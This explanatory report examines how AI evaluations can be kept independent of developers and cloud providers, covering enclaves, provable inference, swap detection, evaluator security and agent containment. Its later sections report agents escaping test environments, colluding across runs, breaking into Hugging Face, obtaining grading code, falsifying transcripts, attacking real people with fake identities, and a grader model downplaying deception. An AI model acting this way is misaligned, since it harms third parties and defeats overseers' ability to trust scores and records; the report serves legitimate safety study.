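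The owner of the machines can often tell from the account and the burst of similar requests that a test is under way, even if it never reads the questions. It can then interfere with the evaluator without affecting other users. It can alter the test records if they are stored on its machines, and the scores if the grading runs there. It can also cut the run short by closing the account or allowing fewer requests, though the evaluator would at least notice this.

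### Five places to run a test

The table shows what the developer could still do under five set-ups. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents.

| Set-up | Serve a different model | Read the questions | See that a test is under way | Alter logs or scores | Cut the run short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
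| Developer's API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own logs; scores only if it does the grading | Yes |
| Developer's hardware, used on site | Yes, but with more risk of discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights on the evaluator's machines | Only by handing over the wrong weights | No | It knows only that it handed over the weights | No | Only through the contract |
| Neutral or government facility | Only by handing over the wrong weights | No, but the facility might | As above | No, but the facility might | Only through the contract |
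| Trusted execution environment | Only by loading the wrong weights at the start | No, if the software is sound | Yes | No, if the software is sound | Yes, if it controls the machine |

Evaluators who work on site can look at the system's settings and question the staff, which makes a swap riskier for the developer, but the developer still holds all five powers.

Moving the weights to the evaluator's machines removes most of these powers. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. The developers of closed models have good reason to refuse, since a stolen copy would let a competitor or a criminal run the model without paying the developer. The evaluator also needs enough hardware. The weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, and holding just two terabytes would take 25 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

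Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy. A government facility could plausibly fill this role because some governments already guard secrets and employ people with security clearance. But the facility would take over most of the powers the developer gave up, and a developer may not want a foreign government, or even its own, to hold its model's weights.

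### Each side has something to hide

The developer wants to hide its weights, and the evaluator wants to hide its test. Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy and define it with sets. Let *P*ᴅ be the information the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ᴇ the information the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴅ be the corresponding sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual if

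*P*ᴅ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴅ ≠ ∅.

*P*ᴅ and *R*ᴇ overlap because the weights and training data that would help an evaluator are also among the developer's most valuable secrets. The other overlap arises because the developer wants to check that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the test questions even though the developer doesn't strictly need to see them.

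Evaluators keep their questions secret so that they stay out of the developer's training data, and because some questions about weapons or cyberattacks are dangerous in themselves. They also have reason to keep the scoring method secret, since knowing it can help a developer cheat. For instance, if the evaluator counts only how many harmful requests a filter catches, the developer can raise the score by also blocking many harmless ones.

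Secrecy also limits how much the developer can help. After an early METR test of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could give much of this help by telling the evaluator more about the model, without seeing the test. Evaluators might then have to rediscover some things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence may be worth the extra work. That seems right when the evaluator wants to reuse a fixed set of questions. Secrecy matters less in a one-off investigation, where there may be no test to protect.

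### One run inside an enclave

An enclave could in principle protect both sides' secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts up from published software and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt material for the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
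3. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing this measurement and the public key. This is remote attestation. The chip signs with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the published software. If somebody has changed the software, the measurements will differ.
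5. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test program and questions.
6. The enclave decrypts everything, computes a digital fingerprint of the model and of the test, and runs the test in a separate compartment so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest.
7. The enclave releases a single overall result. It also publishes a signed statement linking that result to the two fingerprints.

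The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the weights. A malicious test program could leak information about the weights through the result, but a score between 0 and 500 carries only about nine bits, while a small model contains billions.

The same method can show customers that the model they are using got a particular test result. If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, the enclave can check that the model's fingerprint matches the tested one and attach a signed statement confirming this to every answer.

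### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon Web Services enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model for 2025, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to save memory.

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
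| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much, but $5.80 is still trivial for an evaluator. The lower score is more troubling, because the test measured a weaker model than the one a customer would use. The compression and shorter context lowered the score, not the enclave itself.

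Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. Model size is a harder problem. The compressed Llama takes up about 4 gigabytes, and a model of several terabytes is hundreds of times larger. *AViD Workshop 2026 (2026)*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, concludes that current enclave technology is generally unsuitable for the most powerful models.

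OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has also piloted an enclave for AI evaluation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the pilot could only run benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described a more ambitious goal, in which developers would not share their models and evaluators would not share their tests, some of which might be classified.

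Even a fast enclave would suit only some evaluations. If it releases only a single score, the evaluator can't read a strange answer and decide what to ask next, as expert red-teamers often do. Letting the evaluator read the answers would help, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest evaluator to extract secrets.

### When the chip works and the software doesn't

Remote attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is any good. Kang and colleagues examined six systems that run AI models in enclaves and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the checks passed even though the wrong model was running or nobody had verified the settings. A program could also return the right answer while copying the prompt to a log outside the enclave. In November 2026, Phala, a company that offers enclave services, disclosed that an attacker could have read users' requests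 even though the hardware worked as designed.

One remedy is to prove mathematically that the software cannot leak. Kang's group did this for a program that runs models with the Llama 2 7B architecture. They proved that the program cannot create or change any files and can send its output only through one private channel. This guarantee is stronger than a human review, which can miss a rare case, but so far it covers only small models and simple software.

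### Proving which model answered

Cryptography offers a way to check a model's identity without an enclave. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype released in November. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the text. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

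Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. A single high-end GPU then proved about 110 tokens per second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

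An earlier system, VerInf, was much slower. It took about 14 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model and nearly 18 hours to check the proof, although it ran on different hardware (智东西, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, 2026).

Providers are unlikely to spend 72 times as much on every answer, but an evaluation needs far fewer proofs. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system handles up to 1,024 tokens per request and produces its proofs after the model has answered. One GPU could prove 10,000 full-length requests in about 26 hours. An evaluator could also ask for proofs of only a random sample of past answers. If the provider had swapped the model in 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The length limit is more restrictive than the cost, because an AI agent can use far more than 1,024 tokens on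 a single task.

FlashProve does not by itself prove that the model tested is the model deployed. If the evaluator receives proofs but the public doesn't, the developer could test one model and sell another, and every proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove some of its answers to customers, and those proofs would have to match the fingerprint from the evaluation. An evaluator could collect these proofs through an ordinary customer account. Any later change to the weights, even a harmless one, would produce a new fingerprint, so everyone could at least see that the old evaluation concerned a different model.

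A matching fingerprint covers only the weights. A commercial AI product also has filters, hidden instructions and tools, and changing these can make the same model safer or more dangerous. FlashProve also does not hide the questions from the provider, which has to read them to answer them.

The proofs are only as reliable as the software that checks them. Anthropic's team verified the method with the proof assistant Lean but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match. The program that produces the proofs has no such verification. A bug there shouldn't make a false proof pass, but it might leak information about the weights. According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to use the system.

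### Looking for a swapped model in the answers

If a developer won't provide proofs, an evaluator can look for statistical signs that the model has been swapped. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods against three tricks: using a compressed model, swapping the model in a random share of requests, and behaving well only on benchmarks. The last is the most worrying for safety evaluations. To catch it, an evaluator needs questions that look like ordinary customers' requests.

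These tests can miss a real swap or raise a false alarm. False alarms are hard to avoid because honest providers run the same model with different settings and hardware, which slightly changes its answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. It stayed within the paper's limit on false alarms for all 26 honest services checked. With a few hundred requests, costing only cents in total, it could detect a provider that swapped the model 10% of the time.

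Rarer swaps are harder to detect. In 300 requests, a 10% swap produces about 30 suspicious answers, while a 1% swap produces only three. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many tests. If a test wrongly flags an honest provider 5% of the time, an evaluator that checks 40 honest providers every month will wrongly flag about two of them each month. An evaluator should therefore run a second test before publicly accusing a provider.

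API-TAIL also needs a reference copy of the model to score the answers, so it suits open-weight models much better than closed ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which fingerprints a model's internal calculations, has the same limitation. It produced no false alarms and no misses in experiments, but the provider has to supply the fingerprints and the checker has to repeat the calculations.

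An evaluator could ask a closed model the same questions before release and again afterwards through an ordinary customer account, then compare the answers. A difference would show that something had changed, but not why. The developer may, for example, have added safeguards in response to the evaluator's findings.

### Guarding other people's secrets

An evaluator that runs tests on its own machines has to protect whatever the developer gives it. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how hard this is even for an organisation that takes security seriously. METR (2026) explains that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in an app written largely by AI had silently disabled the requirement. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about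 $600,000 worth of access to public models.

METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so many tokens. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit. Free tokens can therefore make an evaluator less secure as well as less independent.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models tried to break into METR's systems and sent phishing messages to its staff. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also included some sensitive data. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw.

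METR already had strict rules. In February, it described six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models and mock interrogations to train new staff not to reveal secrets. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation could see its answers. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending.

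The consequences would have been much worse if METR had held the weights of an unreleased model, because a stolen copy of a model can't be cancelled the way METR could cancel the stolen key. The evaluator's machines also have to keep the model from getting out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which a configuration error in an outside evaluator's test environment gave Claude models internet access, and the models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, broke into real computer systems.

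For these reasons, giving every evaluator a full copy of every model would be unwise. A few well-protected facilities could hold the weights while smaller evaluators sent their tests there. This would give up some separation, since the facility could see the tests, but developers would be much more likely to agree to it.

### Where the chip maker still has to be trusted

All of an enclave's guarantees depend on the company that makes the chip. If the chip maker signed a false statement, or a thief stole its keys, an evaluator could receive a valid certificate for a test that never took place. Both sides' secrets would be at risk too. *AViD Workshop 2026* also warns that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular problem when the machine is in the developer's data centre, because the developer can open the case, so putting the machine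 in a neutral building would help.

FlashProve's proofs don't require this trust, because they rest on mathematics and the customer can check them on any computer. The statistical tests don't require it either. An evaluator that uses its own machines still relies on its chips working properly, but it doesn't need the manufacturer to vouch for them.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes the result more trustworthy but the weights and questions less safe. Suppose each manufacturer's enclave has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. With two manufacturers, the chance that both certificates are false is only 0.04%, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights or the questions rises to almost 4%. In the prototype, Amazon vouched for the hardware. It also rents out the machines and is a major investor in Anthropic.

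## Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and witnesses

Like Amazon, other compute providers can have several roles, such as selling computing to a developer, owning part of it, and supplying the evaluator, sometimes free of charge. Google rents machines to Anthropic, owns more than a tenth of it, and gave cloud credits to AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages. Google also sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude.

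### Who owns and supplies whom

| Provider | Developer | Stake | Sales to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converted all its loan notes into shares | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Undisclosed part of a $26 billion share sale to suppliers | $30 billion, agreed in November 2025 |
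| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, possibly less since | $10 billion from July to September 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of shares from the same sale (under 1%), plus any earlier holding | Chips, largely through cloud companies |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports Nvidia's purchase.

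Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control of the company. This limits what the two investors can make Anthropic do, but they still gain when its share price rises. At the listing price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. If a damaging evaluation lowered the price by 1%, Amazon would lose about $1.6 billion and Google about $1.5 billion.

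The supply contracts probably matter less than their size suggests. Anthropic has to pay "regardless of actual usage", so a scandal would not reduce these payments unless it threatened Anthropic's ability to pay. Sales through the cloud companies' online marketplaces are more sensitive to bad news. They brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee from them.

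Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI. The $10 billion in the table was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for the quarter, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis of company filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using company information up to September 2024. The terms varied, but they included rights for the investors to be consulted, some control rights, and access to the developers' sensitive technical information. In some cases, the partners could place engineers in each other's companies.

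Cloud companies therefore gained inside access to AI developers about two years before METR's first embedded assessment, even though they were building competing models. They had money and computing power to offer in return. Their access weakens the argument that developers' secrets are too valuable to show to a non-profit evaluator, which has no product to improve with them.

### Authority over the test and over its resources

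Adan and colleagues give the most detailed account of how dependence on a provider affects an evaluator. Their PAAI framework has four parts: power, access, adequacy and independence.

They divide power over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority covers what the evaluation tests, how it scores the answers and who writes up the findings. An institute can have some design authority by contributing tasks to an evaluation whose rules someone else has set. Infrastructure authority covers the computing, data, funding and model access the evaluation needs. Credits give an evaluator only part of this authority because the provider can withdraw them, while a grant gives it in full.

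Access means the terms on which the evaluator gets its resources, such as how long they last and who can renew them. Adequacy means that the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence means that the evaluator can choose a target, run and repeat the test, publish, and continue, all without anyone else's approval.

The two kinds of authority can combine in four ways:

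| Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Name in the framework | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition |
| The evaluator | Others | Dependent innovation | AfroBench |
| Mostly others | Others | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's institute in the joint tests |
| Others | The evaluator | Execution without design | The EU AI Office in the joint test of AI agents |

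The framework is useful because these arrangements need different remedies. More computing power would help a team like AfroBench's but would not give Kenya's institute a say in how the joint tests are scored.

The coding rules nearly guarantee the finding that African teams with only design authority were never rated above "partial" independence. A team is rated "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a team that ran its own test on revocable credits could not have been rated higher, however freely it worked. None of the twelve case descriptions mentions a provider withdrawing credits because of a finding.

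Lelapa AI in South Africa trained and tested its own language model on eight high-end chips, using free credits from Microsoft. IrokoBench, an African language test, had five short-term sources of support. This made it less dependent on any one supporter, but it also meant five applications, and losing one source could still leave a gap in the test. Providers' programmes generally make researchers reapply, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

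An independent evaluation can also be cheap. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of chip time, which would cost $200 at $10 an hour, and the SAfriSenti team had no specific funding. A shortage of hardware is not always the problem. A Spanish team used a single consumer graphics card to evaluate an ultrasound model on scans from five African countries, but the African hospitals' only role was to supply the images.

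### Joint tests by government institutes

Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025. Most of the network's ten members are from high-income countries, so the tests help show whether poverty alone explains the African pattern.

The institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models. Australia ran tests in two exercises without leading either. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three, although Canada is rich. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, four institutes that did not lead the exercise contributed substantially to its design, and all of them except Kenya's also ran models.

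The evidence all comes from documents. There are 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it joined, but seven are effectively blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. A role may be missing only because nobody wrote it down, and Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis. Two of the three exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the joint tests are not a fully separate check. Three researchers coded every African case and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they disagreed.

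The study shows that taking part in an evaluation is different from being able to run one, but it does not measure how often dependence on a provider changes a result.

### What a provider can see

The same dependence could make a cloud company useful to outsiders, because the company knows how many machines a developer rents from it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure AI systems, keep records of large customers' computing, verify some of what those customers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules.

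Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and maintenance. They know how many chips a customer has and for how long, and can often measure the chips' activity, electricity use and network traffic. Training a large model is recognisable because thousands of chips work steadily and exchange data in regular patterns. A provider can therefore estimate what type of work is running and how much computing it uses without reading the customer's files.

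The table applies this to questions an evaluator might ask.

| Question | What a provider's ordinary records could show |
|---|---|
| How much computing did the developer use for training? | An upper limit for the work on that provider's machines |
| Did the developer train the model further after the evaluation? | Perhaps that a large training run took place, but not which model it changed; a small update could go unnoticed |
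| Did the developer run the safety test it reported? | No |
| Did customers get the model that the evaluator tested? | No |

The last two answers would require access to the customer's code and data, or hardware that can verify a program without revealing it. Provider records are therefore of little use for checking an individual test, but they could be a good way to check a company's claims about its research. For example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data about training compute. Amazon and Google could have used their billing records to confirm the data on the compute they supplied.

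Identifying the type of work is harder than counting chips. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but in experiments with simpler conditions than those in a commercial data centre. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, and a classifier was wrong about 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would flag about 59 jobs. Only 9 or 10 of them would be undeclared training runs. A provider would have to investigate before accusing anyone, and a developer could also disguise its work or split it between providers.

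The case for relying on such records has weakened since 2024. Heim and colleagues built their American proposals on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A provider that now volunteered a customer's records might be breaking its contract. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk, partly because smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. This is a good objection to rules that use compute to measure danger, but it matters less if the records only serve to check whether a developer reported its compute honestly.

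### Would a provider expose its own investment?

Heim and colleagues recognise the conflict of interest. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a cloud provider and a developer are close partners or the same company, since both profit from rapid progress in AI. Google DeepMind is the extreme case, because the same company owns both the developer and the machines it uses.

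An episode from June 2026 is evidence that a cloud provider won't always protect its investment. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw during a scheduled call with White House officials and repeated it to the Treasury secretary. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew its most powerful models. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, so Amazon had a lot to lose as an investor.

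The account relies on unnamed people familiar with Amazon. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), is more cautious, citing one source who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who raised concerns.

Even if every detail is right, the episode is limited evidence about cloud companies as witnesses. Amazon found the flaw by testing a released model, as other customers could have done, and did not hand over confidential records of what Anthropic was doing on Amazon's machines. Amazon also sells competing models, so it had a commercial reason to speak as well as one to stay silent. Jassy reportedly said he was also worried about other developers' models, which makes an attack on a competitor a less likely explanation. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a witness whose interests might favour either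 speaking or staying silent.

A legal duty to report would help. Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions by their customers, but they don't always do it. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its American anti-money-laundering controls. A bank also usually has less at stake in a single customer than Amazon has in Anthropic.

Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, whistleblower protection, licences for providers, and limits on the closest partnerships. Limiting partnerships would be the most direct of these measures and probably the most expensive. Before Anthropic's listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion. Under such limits, Anthropic would have needed to find that money elsewhere.

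A cheaper approach would be to give providers less discretion. A regulator could require them to keep raw usage records for several years and could inspect a random sample, instead of relying on them to decide what looks suspicious. It could then compare the records with the developer's own figures and with electricity use. A provider could still falsify its records, but it would have to do so consistently and involve more people. Developers would lose some confidentiality, because the regulator would learn when each one was training a large model and roughly how large it was.

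### Giving evaluators computing that nobody can take away

The smallest change would be credits that the provider can't revoke. A provider could commit a fixed amount of computing for three years and let an independent body manage the account. The commitment should be in hours of chip time, because the provider could reduce what a dollar amount buys by raising its prices. The provider would still need to be able to suspend the account in an emergency, such as the theft of METR's API key, but the independent body could review any suspension within a few days. An evaluator might also be tempted to please the provider as the three years run out.

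Cash would let the evaluator choose its provider, but credits often cost a provider less than their list price. If computing listed at $1 million costs $400,000 to supply, a provider could spend that $400,000 on either $1 million in credits or a cash grant that buys only 40% as much computing at list prices. For a small evaluator, the additional computing may be worth the extra dependence.

Public computing removes the commercial provider from the decision. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Reserving 1% of them for evaluators would provide about 475,000 chip-hours a year, more than 20,000 times what Sunbird's study used. But public programmes can also depend on companies. The American government's National AI Research Resource began in 2024 as a pilot that included $20 million in credits from Microsoft.

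Public machines are most useful for testing open-weight models, building new tests and scoring answers. They can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Whoever allocates time on these machines also gains influence, so a government that promotes a national AI company should not be able to cancel an evaluator's allocation after a critical report.

An evaluator could also rent from a provider that owns no part of the developer. Few large providers would qualify for a test of Anthropic, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold its shares. Even a provider without shares can have a strong interest in a developer's success, as Oracle does in OpenAI's, having reportedly agreed in 2025 to sell it about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. A university computing centre or a small cloud company would have fewer conflicts but less hardware and perhaps weaker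 security. An evaluator that has to use a conflicted provider should at least name the provider in its report, and state what stake the provider has in the developer and whether it can cut off the evaluator's computing.

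## Keeping the test apart from the system being tested

Contracts, disclosures of interest and the risk of losing money if caught cheating can restrain developers, donors and cloud companies, but not the AI system under test. A model that only answers questions has few ways to interfere with a test, though it could underperform on purpose. An agent that runs programs for many hours may be able to reach the computer that scores it, or people who have nothing to do with the test.

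An agent can do this without hidden aims, because developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and badly made tasks sometimes reward cheating. To see where this can lead, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model without this training did not behave as badly.

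### Four boundaries

An evaluator has to keep an agent apart from the outside world, the scoring code, the records of the test and the other systems under test. The table shows what happened at each boundary in two evaluations in July 2026, one by OpenAI and one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Boundary | What a breach does | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world | Harms strangers, and lets the agent get outside help | Agents broke into Hugging Face | AISI left the internet open, and agents acted against real people |
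| Scoring code | The score stops measuring the skill | Some agents obtained grading code and changed settings | No known breach |
| Records | Nobody can be sure what the agent did | Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined | An agent edited its public activity to look harmless; no known change to AISI's own records |
| Other systems under test | Runs stop being separate trials | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | An agent left messages that later agents used |

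The last boundary affects the statistics even if nobody comes to harm. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* runs reveal only as much about the average result as

*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*ρ*)

separate runs would. With 100 runs and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about nine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But METR found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

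METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the required method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the targets, and agents with these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their results, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had not set one up.

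METR's inquiry covered events up to 13 July. OpenAI has since reported that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

Scores from such a test could mislead in either direction. A pass on an impossible task would overstate an agent's skill at the intended method. A fail would be weak evidence that the agent was harmless, because agents that could not complete their tasks had just helped break into a real company.

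The records were less badly damaged. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small, obvious experiments, though it can't rule out having missed subtler changes. When agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which must have made it easier for METR to work out their motives.

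### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI chooses its own tests and runs them in its own environment. In July, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the models' full abilities. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

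Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five. This is a weak estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because some agents found and used messages and accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The affected runs may therefore not be independent of each other.

AISI had opened the connection itself, so no agent had to escape. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The first unsanctioned actions took place on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. It then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

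An evaluator that builds its own test environment is harder for a developer to influence, but it also becomes responsible for containing the agent. Separation from the developer does not protect third parties whom the agent attacks. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing.

Sealing the environment can also make the test less realistic. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that some security firms think only realistic conditions can show what a model can do. A model may also behave differently if it notices that the environment is artificial. But an evaluator could provide many of the tools an agent needs inside a sealed environment, with separate copies for each run so that agents can't communicate through them.

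AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, reviewed its test designs and resumed most of the tests. AISI also searched its old records for similar behaviour, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

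### How containment gives developers more control

When containment fails, developers have good reason to supervise evaluators more closely. After AISI's incident and the break-ins at another evaluator, Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Evaluators that had done nothing wrong presumably lost access too. Anthropic let the tests resume after asking outside testers to commit to practices including a sealed environment without internet access by default, tasks that the agent can solve, explicit limits in the instructions, and a live monitor that ends a run if the agent breaks those limits.

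These precautions are sensible, but if a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop unsanctioned actions. This gives the developer a say in the test's design and may show it what the test contains. It would be better for a body with no model under test to set the requirements and check that evaluators meet them. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, could be a starting point. It advises testers to limit agents' permissions, rehearse emergency shutdowns and not rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

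An experiment supports the advice about prompts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 extra pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the test. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

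An evaluator also has a stake in how people explain its own accident. AISI would look better if the model were to blame, but it conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic, which would look better if the test environment were to blame, acknowledged failures in its model's alignment. However, the two organisations shared findings as they worked, so their reports are not fully separate evidence. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

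### AI models as graders and investigators

Evaluators use AI models to grade answers and, increasingly, to monitor runs and read transcripts, because there is too much material for people to get through. Many transcripts in METR's Hugging Face inquiry were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per million tokens. METR's team gave much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

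GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators depended on one of the models they were investigating. METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was deceptive. This bias is more worrying than random error because it would make the agents look better than they were.

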